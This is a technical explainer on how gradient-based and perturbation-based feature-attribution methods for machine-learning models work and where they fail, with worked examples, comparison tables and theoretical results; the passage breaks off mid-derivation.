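# Gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution: how each works and where each fails

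## What gradient maps and occlusion maps compute

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score for how much it contributed to that output. A feature is whatever unit the analyst chooses to score, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word or a table column. For a photograph, the scores have the same layout as the picture, so software can show them as a heatmap.

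Most attribution methods fall into two families. Gradient-based methods compute scores from derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Perturbation-based methods change or remove features, run the model again and record how the output changes. The resulting heatmaps look similar, but they measure different quantities except in very simple models.

### Two classifiers and the numbers they produce

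Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a convolutional network, a neural network that passes small learned filters over an image, on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. One of their test photographs shows a Pomeranian dog and a tennis ball, and the network has a category for each.

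In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained several networks to grade sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. These networks can't do arithmetic on words, so they first replace each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A gradient-based method scores every number in the list, and the analyst combines these scores into one per word, usually by adding them up.

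The last layer of such a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(class k) = exp(Sₖ) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + … + exp(Sₙ)]

where Sₖ is the logit of class k. Suppose that the only classes were Pomeranian, tennis ball and car, with logits of 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities come to about 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. The probability of "Pomeranian" therefore depends on all three logits. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits for this reason when they generated images typical of a class, since an optimiser can raise the probability of a class merely by lowering the scores of the others. Practice in attribution varies. Zeiler and Fergus mapped probabilities,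 while the survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, takes the logit as the output to explain. In the formulas that follow, S(x) is whichever output the analyst has chosen to explain for the input x.

A baseline is the value, or the whole input, that stands for the absence of a feature. Crediting a feature with part of an output means comparing the output with what it would have been without the feature, but a network has no setting for "nothing here", because every pixel must have some value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a black image for object recognition and an all-zero embedding for text, and they advise developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the population average, a sample from the training data and a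 blurred copy of the image. In perturbation-based methods the baseline is usually called the fill value, and the choice can change the scores considerably.

### Gradient-based methods

The simplest gradient-based attribution is the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues. They start from a linear classifier, whose score is S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Here the size of the weight wᵢ shows how strongly pixel i moves the score. A deep network is not linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one particular image a linear formula approximates it well (mathematicians call this the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights in that formula are the partial derivatives of the score:

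wᵢ = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

To compute the map, the analyst runs the image forward through the network, picks a class, and runs backpropagation from the score of that class down to the pixels. Backpropagation is the procedure that trains neural networks. In training it yields derivatives with respect to the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are with respect to the input. A colour pixel has three of them, one per channel, so Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute values and keep the largest:

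saliency of a pixel = max(|∂S/∂red|, |∂S/∂green|, |∂S/∂blue|)

A single backward pass scores every pixel. A pixel gets a high value if the class score is very sensitive to small changes in it, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. They used the maps to separate objects from their backgrounds and entered the resulting bounding boxes in the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, although their network was trained only on category labels, without bounding boxes. The maps therefore contain information about where an object is, but the contest did not measure whether the network relied on the pixels they highlight.

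Taking absolute values discards the sign. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and a negative one means that darkening it would. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that maps of photographs were clearer without the sign. They suggested, plausibly, that this is because a white ball on a dark background and a dark ball on a bright background produce derivatives of opposite sign, though both are balls. In the standard data set of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive derivative does indicate evidence for the class.

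The same paper introduced SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

where M is the saliency map and each ε is a fresh draw of random Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues got good pictures with noise whose standard deviation was 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies. The result is still a map of slopes, averaged over a small neighbourhood of the image.

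Gradient × input multiplies each derivative, with its sign, by the value of the feature:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explain the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. This assumes that the slope at x stays the same all the way to xᵢ = 0. They applied it to DNA, where each position in the sequence has four inputs, one for each possible letter, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the rest, so the multiplication keeps only the derivative for the letter present. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method, passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to the weighted activations of the units below. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that it reduces to gradient × input when all the activation functions are piecewise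 linear and the calculation includes the bias terms.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the single slope at x with an average of slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a black baseline, the points on this line are copies of the photograph that brighten from black to the original as α goes from 0 to 1. The analyst computes the gradient at evenly spaced steps, averages the gradients for each feature, and multiplies each average by the difference between that feature's input and baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. The scores should add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. If they don't, the analyst needs more steps.

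In one experiment, the method scored the words in questions given to a network that predicts what type of answer each question calls for. The words "how many" received high scores for a numeric answer, as expected. In one yes/no question, the name "charles" received a high score, which suggests that the network learned a chance pattern in the training data.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) computes its attribution map from a chosen layer of a convolutional network rather than from the input pixels. It weights each filter's response map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps together.

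All of these methods require the model's weights and an output that is differentiable with respect to the input, at least almost everywhere. They can't be used on a commercial model that returns only its answers. They are also not useful for a decision-tree ensemble, because its output changes only in jumps and its derivative is zero between them.

### Perturbation-based methods

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network was identifying the object in a picture or drawing on the surrounding scene. They placed a grey square over one part of the image, ran the network, noted the probability of the correct class, moved the square and repeated the process until it had visited the whole picture. Subtracting each result from the original output gives the occlusion score:

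score of a patch = S(x) − S(x with the patch replaced by the fill value)

In the Pomeranian photograph, the probability of the correct class fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square hid the face but left the ball in view, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest filter in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering, but covering a wheel hurt the classification most. Activity inside the network can therefore be a poor guide to the effect on the final output, which is what occlusion measures.

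An occlusion score can also be negative, meaning that the class score rose when the patch disappeared. *Grad-CAM*, whose experiments include occlusion maps for comparison, suggests that such a patch may contain evidence for some other class. The square can be of any size, and in the limit it shrinks to one feature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use this version, with zero as the fill value, as their standard perturbation method:

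scoreᵢ = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0)

For text, the equivalent is to leave out one word at a time. Li and colleagues measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label:

score of a word = [log P(label, full sentence) − log P(label, word erased)] / |log P(label, full sentence)|

A positive score means that erasing the word hurt the prediction. In the paper's best network, "masterpiece" had the highest average score of any word, taken over the test sentences in which each word occurs. Negative scores helped find mistakes. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which the data set labels as strongly positive, "bonehead" scored −0.82. Erasing it cut the size of the correct label's log-probability by 82 percent, which is comparable to raising that label's probability from 20 to about 75 percent. The network had apparently treated "bonehead" as a criticism of the film.

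Occlusion and leave-one-out remove one thing and keep everything else. The remaining methods remove features in combinations. LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes random subsets of words, or greys out random sets of super-pixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), and queries the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model g with a limited number of terms to the answers, by minimising

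Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

over the altered copies z, where f is the model's probability for the class and the weight π is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. In the post they examined, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had found a shortcut that accuracy alone would never have revealed.

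SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among the members of a team. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time, in some order, and noting how far the expected output moves when feature i joins. The SHAP score of the feature is the average of these movements over all possible orders. With only two features it is

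φ₁ = ½ × [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

where v is the model's expected output given the features in brackets. The second half of the formula is an occlusion score: the output with everything present, minus the output without feature 1. For n features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)]

with the sum running over every set T of features that excludes i. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average prediction. Lundberg and Lee also showed that a regression like LIME's, with a particular choice of weights, yields the same values; they named that procedure Kernel SHAP.

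Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover the image with many random masks. Each mask starts as a coarse grid of ones and zeros, which the method enlarges to the size of the picture with soft edges and shifts by a random amount. The score of a pixel is a weighted average of its visibility across the masks:

score of a pixel = [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ f(x under mask Mₖ) × Mₖ(pixel)

where N is the number of masks, E[M] the pixel's average visibility and f the probability of the class. Leaving the soft edges aside, *Explaining by Removing* (2020) reads this as the mean prediction when the pixel is visible. It is not a drop, then, and even an irrelevant pixel gets a positive score, so only the comparison between pixels carries information. In one example, a standard network had found a cow in a picture of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep, and Petsiuk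 and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few sheep of that colour.

These methods don't require access to the model's internals, only the ability to query it and some way to blank out a feature, so they work on any type of model. The newsgroup classifier was a support vector machine, and Ribeiro and colleagues explained random forests in the same way. However, most perturbation-based methods run the model many times for each explanation.

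### Local sensitivity and removal effect

A saliency map of the Pomeranian measures how the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. An occlusion map of the same photograph measures how much the score falls when part of the dog is gone. Ancona and colleagues show with a small financial example that these quantities can rank the same features in opposite order. A linear model predicts the capital that two investments will have produced after ten years:

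capital = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The derivatives of the final capital with respect to the two investments are 1.05 and 10, whatever the amounts. An extra dollar is therefore better put into the second investment, where it brings in almost ten times as much. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000. It would be $105,000 lower without the first investment, but only $10,000 lower without the second. The first investment therefore contributed far more to the final capital, even though the final capital is far more sensitive to the second.

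| Score | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 1.05 | 10 |
| Gradient × input | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Drop when the investment goes to zero | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| SHAP, if the average client invests $95,000 and $200 | 5,250 | 8,000 |

The first and second rows differ because the second multiplies the derivative by the input. The derivative is in dollars of final capital per dollar invested, so multiplying it by the dollars invested gives an amount of final capital, which can be compared directly with the capital lost when the investment is set to zero. In a linear model the two amounts are equal. The last row uses invented averages and Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent features, wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ). The ranking reverses again because the effect of removing a feature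 always depends on what replaces it, and this row compares the client with a typical client instead of someone who invested nothing.

Ancona and colleagues call the derivative a local attribution and the removal effect a global one. These terms can be confusing because elsewhere in the field "local" means that an explanation concerns a single prediction, which is true of all the methods here. "Local sensitivity" and "removal effect" are less ambiguous. Saliency maps and SmoothGrad measure local sensitivity. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, leave-one-out and SHAP all aim to measure an effect relative to a baseline, and LIME and RISE do so more loosely. Ancona and colleagues argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want the removal effect, and that local sensitivity suits tasks such as building adversarial examples, which are inputs minimally altered to make a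 model fail. That seems right when someone asks why the network answered "Pomeranian". But someone who wants to know which small change to a loan application would most raise its score needs the derivative.

When the model is nonlinear, gradient × input no longer gives the exact effect of removing a feature. For the one-feature model S(x) = x², at x = 3 with a baseline of zero, the derivative is 6 and gradient × input is 18, but setting the feature to zero lowers the output by only 9. Integrated Gradients also gives 9, because it uses the average slope between 0 and 3 instead of the slope at 3, where the function is steepest on that interval. With several features, Integrated Gradients and occlusion can disagree, because Integrated Gradients moves all the features away from the baseline together, while occlusion changes one and leaves the others unchanged.

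## When the two agree, and how redundant or interacting features separate them

Occlusion takes no derivatives, yet an occlusion score equals an average slope multiplied by the feature's value. To see this, keep every feature except i fixed, and let h(t) be the output when feature i has the value t. With a fill value of zero, the occlusion score is h(xᵢ) − h(0). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this difference is the integral of the slope h′(t) from 0 to xᵢ. Writing t as αxᵢ, with α running from 0 to 1, gives the identity in the form that Ancona and colleagues use:

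S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x with xᵢ replaced by αxᵢ)/∂xᵢ dα

Gradient × input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients (IG) can all be written as a feature's value times a slope. Gradient × input uses the slope at the input. Occlusion uses the average slope as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value, and IG, with a zero baseline, uses the average slope as all the features move together.

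In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the three scores are equal, as they were for the two investments. When the output curves with a single feature, gradient × input differs from the other two, as in the earlier example of x². Occlusion and IG still agree on a sum such as x₁² + x₂², because the slope for x₁ does not depend on x₂. They can differ only if features interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

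### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues turned this into a test. An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n features, the scores in the group add up to the drop in the output when the whole group goes to zero:

sum of the scores in the group = S(x) − S(x with the whole group set to zero)

Single-feature occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-n for n = 1 by construction. IG satisfies it when n is the total number of features, because the property is then the same as completeness. Ancona and colleagues compared these two methods with gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network and approximates IG in a single pass. They proved that if the model is linear, all five methods give identical scores and satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. They argued that none of the five can satisfy it for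 every n if the model is nonlinear.

The proof relies on each feature having only one score. Sensitivity-1 requires that score to equal the effect of removing the feature alone. Sensitivity-2 then requires the joint effect of removing any pair to equal the sum of the two separate effects, which fails for features that interact. The proof assumes that every nonlinear model contains such a pair, but x₁² + x₂² does not. Occlusion and IG satisfy Sensitivity-n for that function at every n, so they require only that features don't interact, which is a weaker condition than linearity. Gradient × input fails for the same function even at n = 1.

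Since real networks contain interactions, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes to satisfying the equation. For each n, they drew 100 random groups of n features from an input and computed the correlation between the groups' summed scores and the actual drops in output. They averaged the result over a thousand inputs per data set and raised n from one to about 80 percent of the features. Correlation is a looser test than the equation, because scores that are all twice too large would still give a correlation of 1.

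The tests on handwritten digits used a fully connected and a convolutional network, each in four versions with different activation functions, and all eight reached an accuracy of about 98 or 99 percent. A small convolutional network reached 80.5 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and Inception V3, a large pretrained photograph classifier, reached 95.9 percent on the images used to test it. Two text models, a shallow network and an LSTM (a recurrent network that processes words in sequence), classified film reviews as positive or negative, each with 87.3 percent accuracy.

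In every experiment, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as n grew. Ancona and colleagues therefore recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and IG or DeepLIFT for the combined effect of many. In some networks, such as the fully connected digit network with tanh activations, gradient × input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods. On Inception V3, all gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect.

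The exception was the shallow review network, where all the methods gave equivalent scores. The correlation was also at its maximum for almost every n, so the network apparently added up the words' contributions without regard to context. The LSTM was equally accurate, but DeepLIFT diverged from IG on it and failed to give meaningful scores. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't predict whether attribution methods will agree on it.

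### Redundant features and features that need each other

Three small functions show what interactions do to the scores. Each has two features, both equal to 1, and a baseline of zero.

| Function | Gradient × input | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Drop when both go to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 3x₂ | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | 5 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
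| x₁ × x₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

In the capped sum min(1, x₁ + x₂), either feature alone can bring the output to its maximum of 1. At the input (1, 1), the features sum to 2, so a small change in either has no effect and both derivatives are zero. Removing one feature leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change and occlusion also gives both features a score of zero, even though removing both lowers the output to zero. IG averages the derivatives along the straight path from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each derivative is 1 until both features reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so IG gives each feature a score of 0.5.

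For the product x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion therefore gives each feature a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2, double the output. Gradient × input gives the same scores because the derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other. Along the IG path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), that derivative rises evenly from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so IG gives each feature a score of 0.5.

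Perturbation is often suggested for flat gradients, and it works when small changes to a feature barely affect the output but removing the feature would lower it. It doesn't work for redundant features. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word alone would make the classifier almost certain that the review is positive. Removing one word at a time would give both a score near zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores praise.

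Ancona and colleagues may have found a real case in an image of a handwritten zero. The network was convolutional with sigmoid activations, and pixel values ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the stroke. IG gave high scores to the blank space inside the zero, but occlusion did not. They then set pixels to 0, a mid-grey on this scale, one at a time in the order each method ranked them. Occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but IG's had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. They suggest that greying a single pixel in the blank centre has little effect while its neighbours are intact, but that greying several lowers the score.

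The most direct repair is to remove features in pairs and compare the result with the single removals:

interaction = S(x) − S(x without 1) − S(x without 2) + S(x without both)

The linear function gives 0, the capped sum −1 and the product +1. A negative value indicates that the two features can substitute for each other, and a positive value that each depends on the other. IG gives (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy, because if three features are each sufficient, removing any two leaves the output unchanged. A 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so a search for interactions needs a fast way to pick candidates.

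Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, avoid the problem by averaging over removals of every size. With zeros standing in for absent features, the capped sum's two features can be added in only two orders. The first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. In the product, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again gets 0.5. LIME's linear fit, with equal weights on all four on-off combinations, also gives (0.5, 0.5) for both functions. Both methods use some altered inputs that lack both features at once.

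With this repair, a feature's score is its Shapley value, which is no longer the effect of removing the feature from this particular input. Redundancy also dilutes the score. If ten features are each sufficient, each gets only 0.1. A clue that the image or text repeats many times can therefore look unimportant even though the output depends entirely on it. The analyst has to score the copies as one group to see the clue's full weight.

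IG and Shapley values don't always divide the credit in the same way either. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. On the straight path to (1, 3), x₁ is always smaller and determines the output alone, so IG gives it all the credit, (1, 0). The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because the output stays at zero until both features are present. Occlusion gives (1, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between IG and Shapley somewhat subjective, and it does depend on the question. IG's answer is better for identifying which feature holds the output down, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that x₂ could be removed.

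### Equivalences between the families

The methods coincide in some cases without any assumption of linearity. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compare SmoothGrad with a variant of LIME for continuous features, which they call C-LIME. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs. Unlike LIME, it gives all the copies equal weight and has no penalty for complicated explanations. It never takes a derivative. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues proved that its expected scores are the same as those of SmoothGrad when both use the same Gaussian noise. If the noise is independent for each feature with variance σ², both equal

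scoreᵢ = cov(aᵢ, S(a)) / σ²

where a is a random noisy copy of the input. This is how a regression computes a slope: the covariance of the feature and the output, divided by the variance of the feature. By a result known as Stein's lemma, the average derivative of a function under Gaussian noise equals the same ratio.

The equality holds for expected scores, which a finite number of copies only approximates. Agarwal and colleagues proved upper bounds on the number of copies needed. The bound for C-LIME grows faster than the number of features, while the bound for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of that number. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer copies than these bounds, and SmoothGrad converged faster. The theorem also doesn't extend to the usual form of LIME, which deletes words or greys out patches. C-LIME is classed as perturbation-based because it perturbs the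 input, but it measures local sensitivity, as a saliency map does.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight attribution methods all fit a linear model to the network over some set of altered inputs. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether the linear model has to match the network's outputs or its gradients.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
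|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input times one random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The same, as the range narrows towards 1 | Slopes |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | Input with some features at zero | Outputs |

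Within this scheme, Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits the model on one set of altered inputs, on some other set its largest error is at least the distance between the model and the closest linear model. For a linear model this distance is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any error. For any other model, one can't say which explanation is best without first specifying the input changes whose effects it should predict.

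Han and colleagues illustrated this with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country, using data from the World Health Organization. The scores fell into two clusters, with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad in one, and gradient × input, IG, occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP in the other. They then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest and checked how little the output changed. The second cluster did best when they set those features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise.

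Han and colleagues also suggest choosing a method that recovers the model when the model is linear. For continuous inputs, this rule favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which return the weights w, over the methods that return w multiplied by x. The rule works for someone who wants to predict the effect of small changes, but not for the investor who asks where the final capital came from.

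### How much explanations disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They usually counted it as disagreement when methods picked different top features, ranked those features differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared.

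Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement in these terms for six methods, not including occlusion: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, IG, LIME and Kernel SHAP. One data set, COMPAS, held records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. On all the models trained on it, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with IG, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. As the investment example predicts, the gradient-based methods split into those that multiply by the input and those that don't. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high.

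The pattern was different for text. Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to sort news sentences by topic and compared the 11 highest-scoring words from each method. For most pairs of methods, less than 10 percent of these words appeared at the same rank in both lists. The gradient-based methods agreed much more with one another than with LIME or Kernel SHAP, and the gradient and gradient × input shared 61 percent of their top words regardless of order. Disagreement was stronger for the German Credit data set, with 20 features, than for COMPAS, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

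For photographs, agreement between methods seems to have depended heavily on whether they scored super-pixels or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, applied to the same super-pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95 percent of their top features. IG and SmoothGrad, applied to single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. These figures don't show that perturbation-based methods are more consistent than gradient-based ones, because the second comparison involved far more features. LIME and Kernel SHAP also alter the image in nearly the same way, while IG and SmoothGrad measure different quantities.

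Measured disagreement between methods thus combines differences in what they measure with errors in measuring it, and a rank correlation can't separate the two. Practitioners often can't either. In a follow-up study by Krishna and colleagues, 86 percent of the responses showed people relying on arbitrary heuristics, such as a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree, to an adjustable degree. Because this changes the model, the resulting agreement may be convenient but can't show which explanation of the original model was right.

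### The impossibility theorem

People often take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) proved in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* that, for a differentiable classifier with continuous inputs, any method whose signs are correct in this sense close to the input must be qualitatively equivalent to the gradient. Further from the input, no method can guarantee correct signs. In one of their examples, a classifier's probability depends on x² and is 0.56 at x = −0.5. Raising x to 0 lowers the probability to 0.50, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73, so no single sign describes both changes.

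Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a stronger result about IG, SHAP and similar methods. IG and SHAP satisfy the properties mentioned in the theorem, and as a consequence a user can infer little from their scores. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy "a small set of reasonable desiderata" at once.

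It applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means the same as it does for IG, except that the baseline may also be a distribution of inputs, in which case the model's average output over that distribution replaces S(x′). Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Now take an input x, one of its features and a radius δ. The user wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows as this feature moves by up to δ in either direction while the others stay fixed. One behaviour might be that the output rises, the other that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and applies some decision rule to it, possibly with an element of chance. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all possible models with the first behaviour, that the rule correctly keeps to the first.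 Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all possible models with the second behaviour, that the rule correctly picks the second. For every decision rule, the theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, which ignores the attribution altogether, reaches equality with 0.5 for both.

The theorem has two further conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values that extends beyond the radius on both sides, and the baseline has some probability of falling inside this range but outside the radius.
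- The set of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two behaviours, it includes every function that follows that behaviour within the radius, whatever the values of the other features, and continues outside as a piecewise linear function with two pieces.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider both conditions mild. Common baselines such as an all-zero input are usually far from the input of interest, and large enough ReLU networks can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

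Two functions of one feature show how the proof works. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, and compare S(x) = x with S(x) = min(1.5x, 2 − x). Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. The gradients at x = 1 do distinguish the models, because the first output rises with x there (gradient +1) and the second falls (gradient −1). Occlusion is not complete in general, so the theorem does not cover it, but with one feature and a fill value of zero it also gives a score of 1 in both models and so cannot distinguish them.

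The gradient succeeds in this example because the question is local. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a small enough radius, a rule based on the gradient can separate insensitive models from sensitive ones without error, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. This guarantee covers only very small changes, so users can't rely on the gradient for larger ones either.

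A worst case over all possible models could be rare in practice. For a simple family of polynomials, S(x) = axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between 25 and 50 percent of the time at x = 1, given a suitable baseline. They then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per data set, they moved single features by up to 10 percent of their range and recorded the actual change in the output. They used these changes to test whether the scores correctly predicted if raising the feature would help and if the output was sensitive to it.

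SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing, perhaps because image networks are further from linear. The image test asked about single pixels, so it has little bearing on whether a heatmap can highlight the right region. The comparison again left out occlusion.

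One of the two ways around the theorem is to know more about the model. For example, knowing that the model is monotonic rules out the function min(1.5x, 2 − x) above. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes, by a different argument, that an explanation of a single prediction by a deep network or random forest gives no information about the decision function unless one can assume that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input.

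The other option is to skip attribution and test the question directly by running the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark that covers ten pixels. The user wants to know whether changing those pixels by 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. Assuming a limit on how steeply the output changes, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms.

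## Flat regions, noise and instability in gradient scores

A gradient can be a misleading measure of a feature's contribution if the output is flat around the input, or if the slope changes so quickly that its value at one point is largely accidental. In the second case, a small change to the input can also produce a very different attribution map.

### Flat regions

To illustrate saturation, a region where the output hardly changes although the input does, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, use a network with a single ReLU:

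f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so gradient × input is also 0. Setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives a score of 1. IG with a zero baseline also gives 1. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, and IG multiplies the average slope of 0.5 by x = 2.

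Saturation is common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) multiplied the pixel values of 30 random ImageNet photographs by a factor α that rose from 0 (black) to 1 (the original), and ran each version through Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. The probability of the top class levelled off for all 30 images, including those with a final probability well below 1, and for most of them it did so by about α = 0.2. The softmax adds some flattening, but the logits and the activations of the layers inside the network levelled off too, so explaining the logit instead of the probability doesn't remove the problem.

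One of Sundararajan and colleagues' photographs shows a reflex camera, which the network recognised with a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the prediction did not need those pixels. Most of the large gradients in the altered image were still outside the camera.

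The same paper reports saturation in an LSTM that predicts the next word of a text. After "the shareholders claimed more", the network gave "than" a probability of 0.53. The gradient score of "more" was −0.0009, while its IG score was 0.66. The extent of saturation varies a lot between networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the output was flat only between α = 0.9 and 1.

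### Why IG only partly escapes

IG includes the steep early part of the path, but it also includes the flat part. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

dS/dα = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S/∂xᵢ

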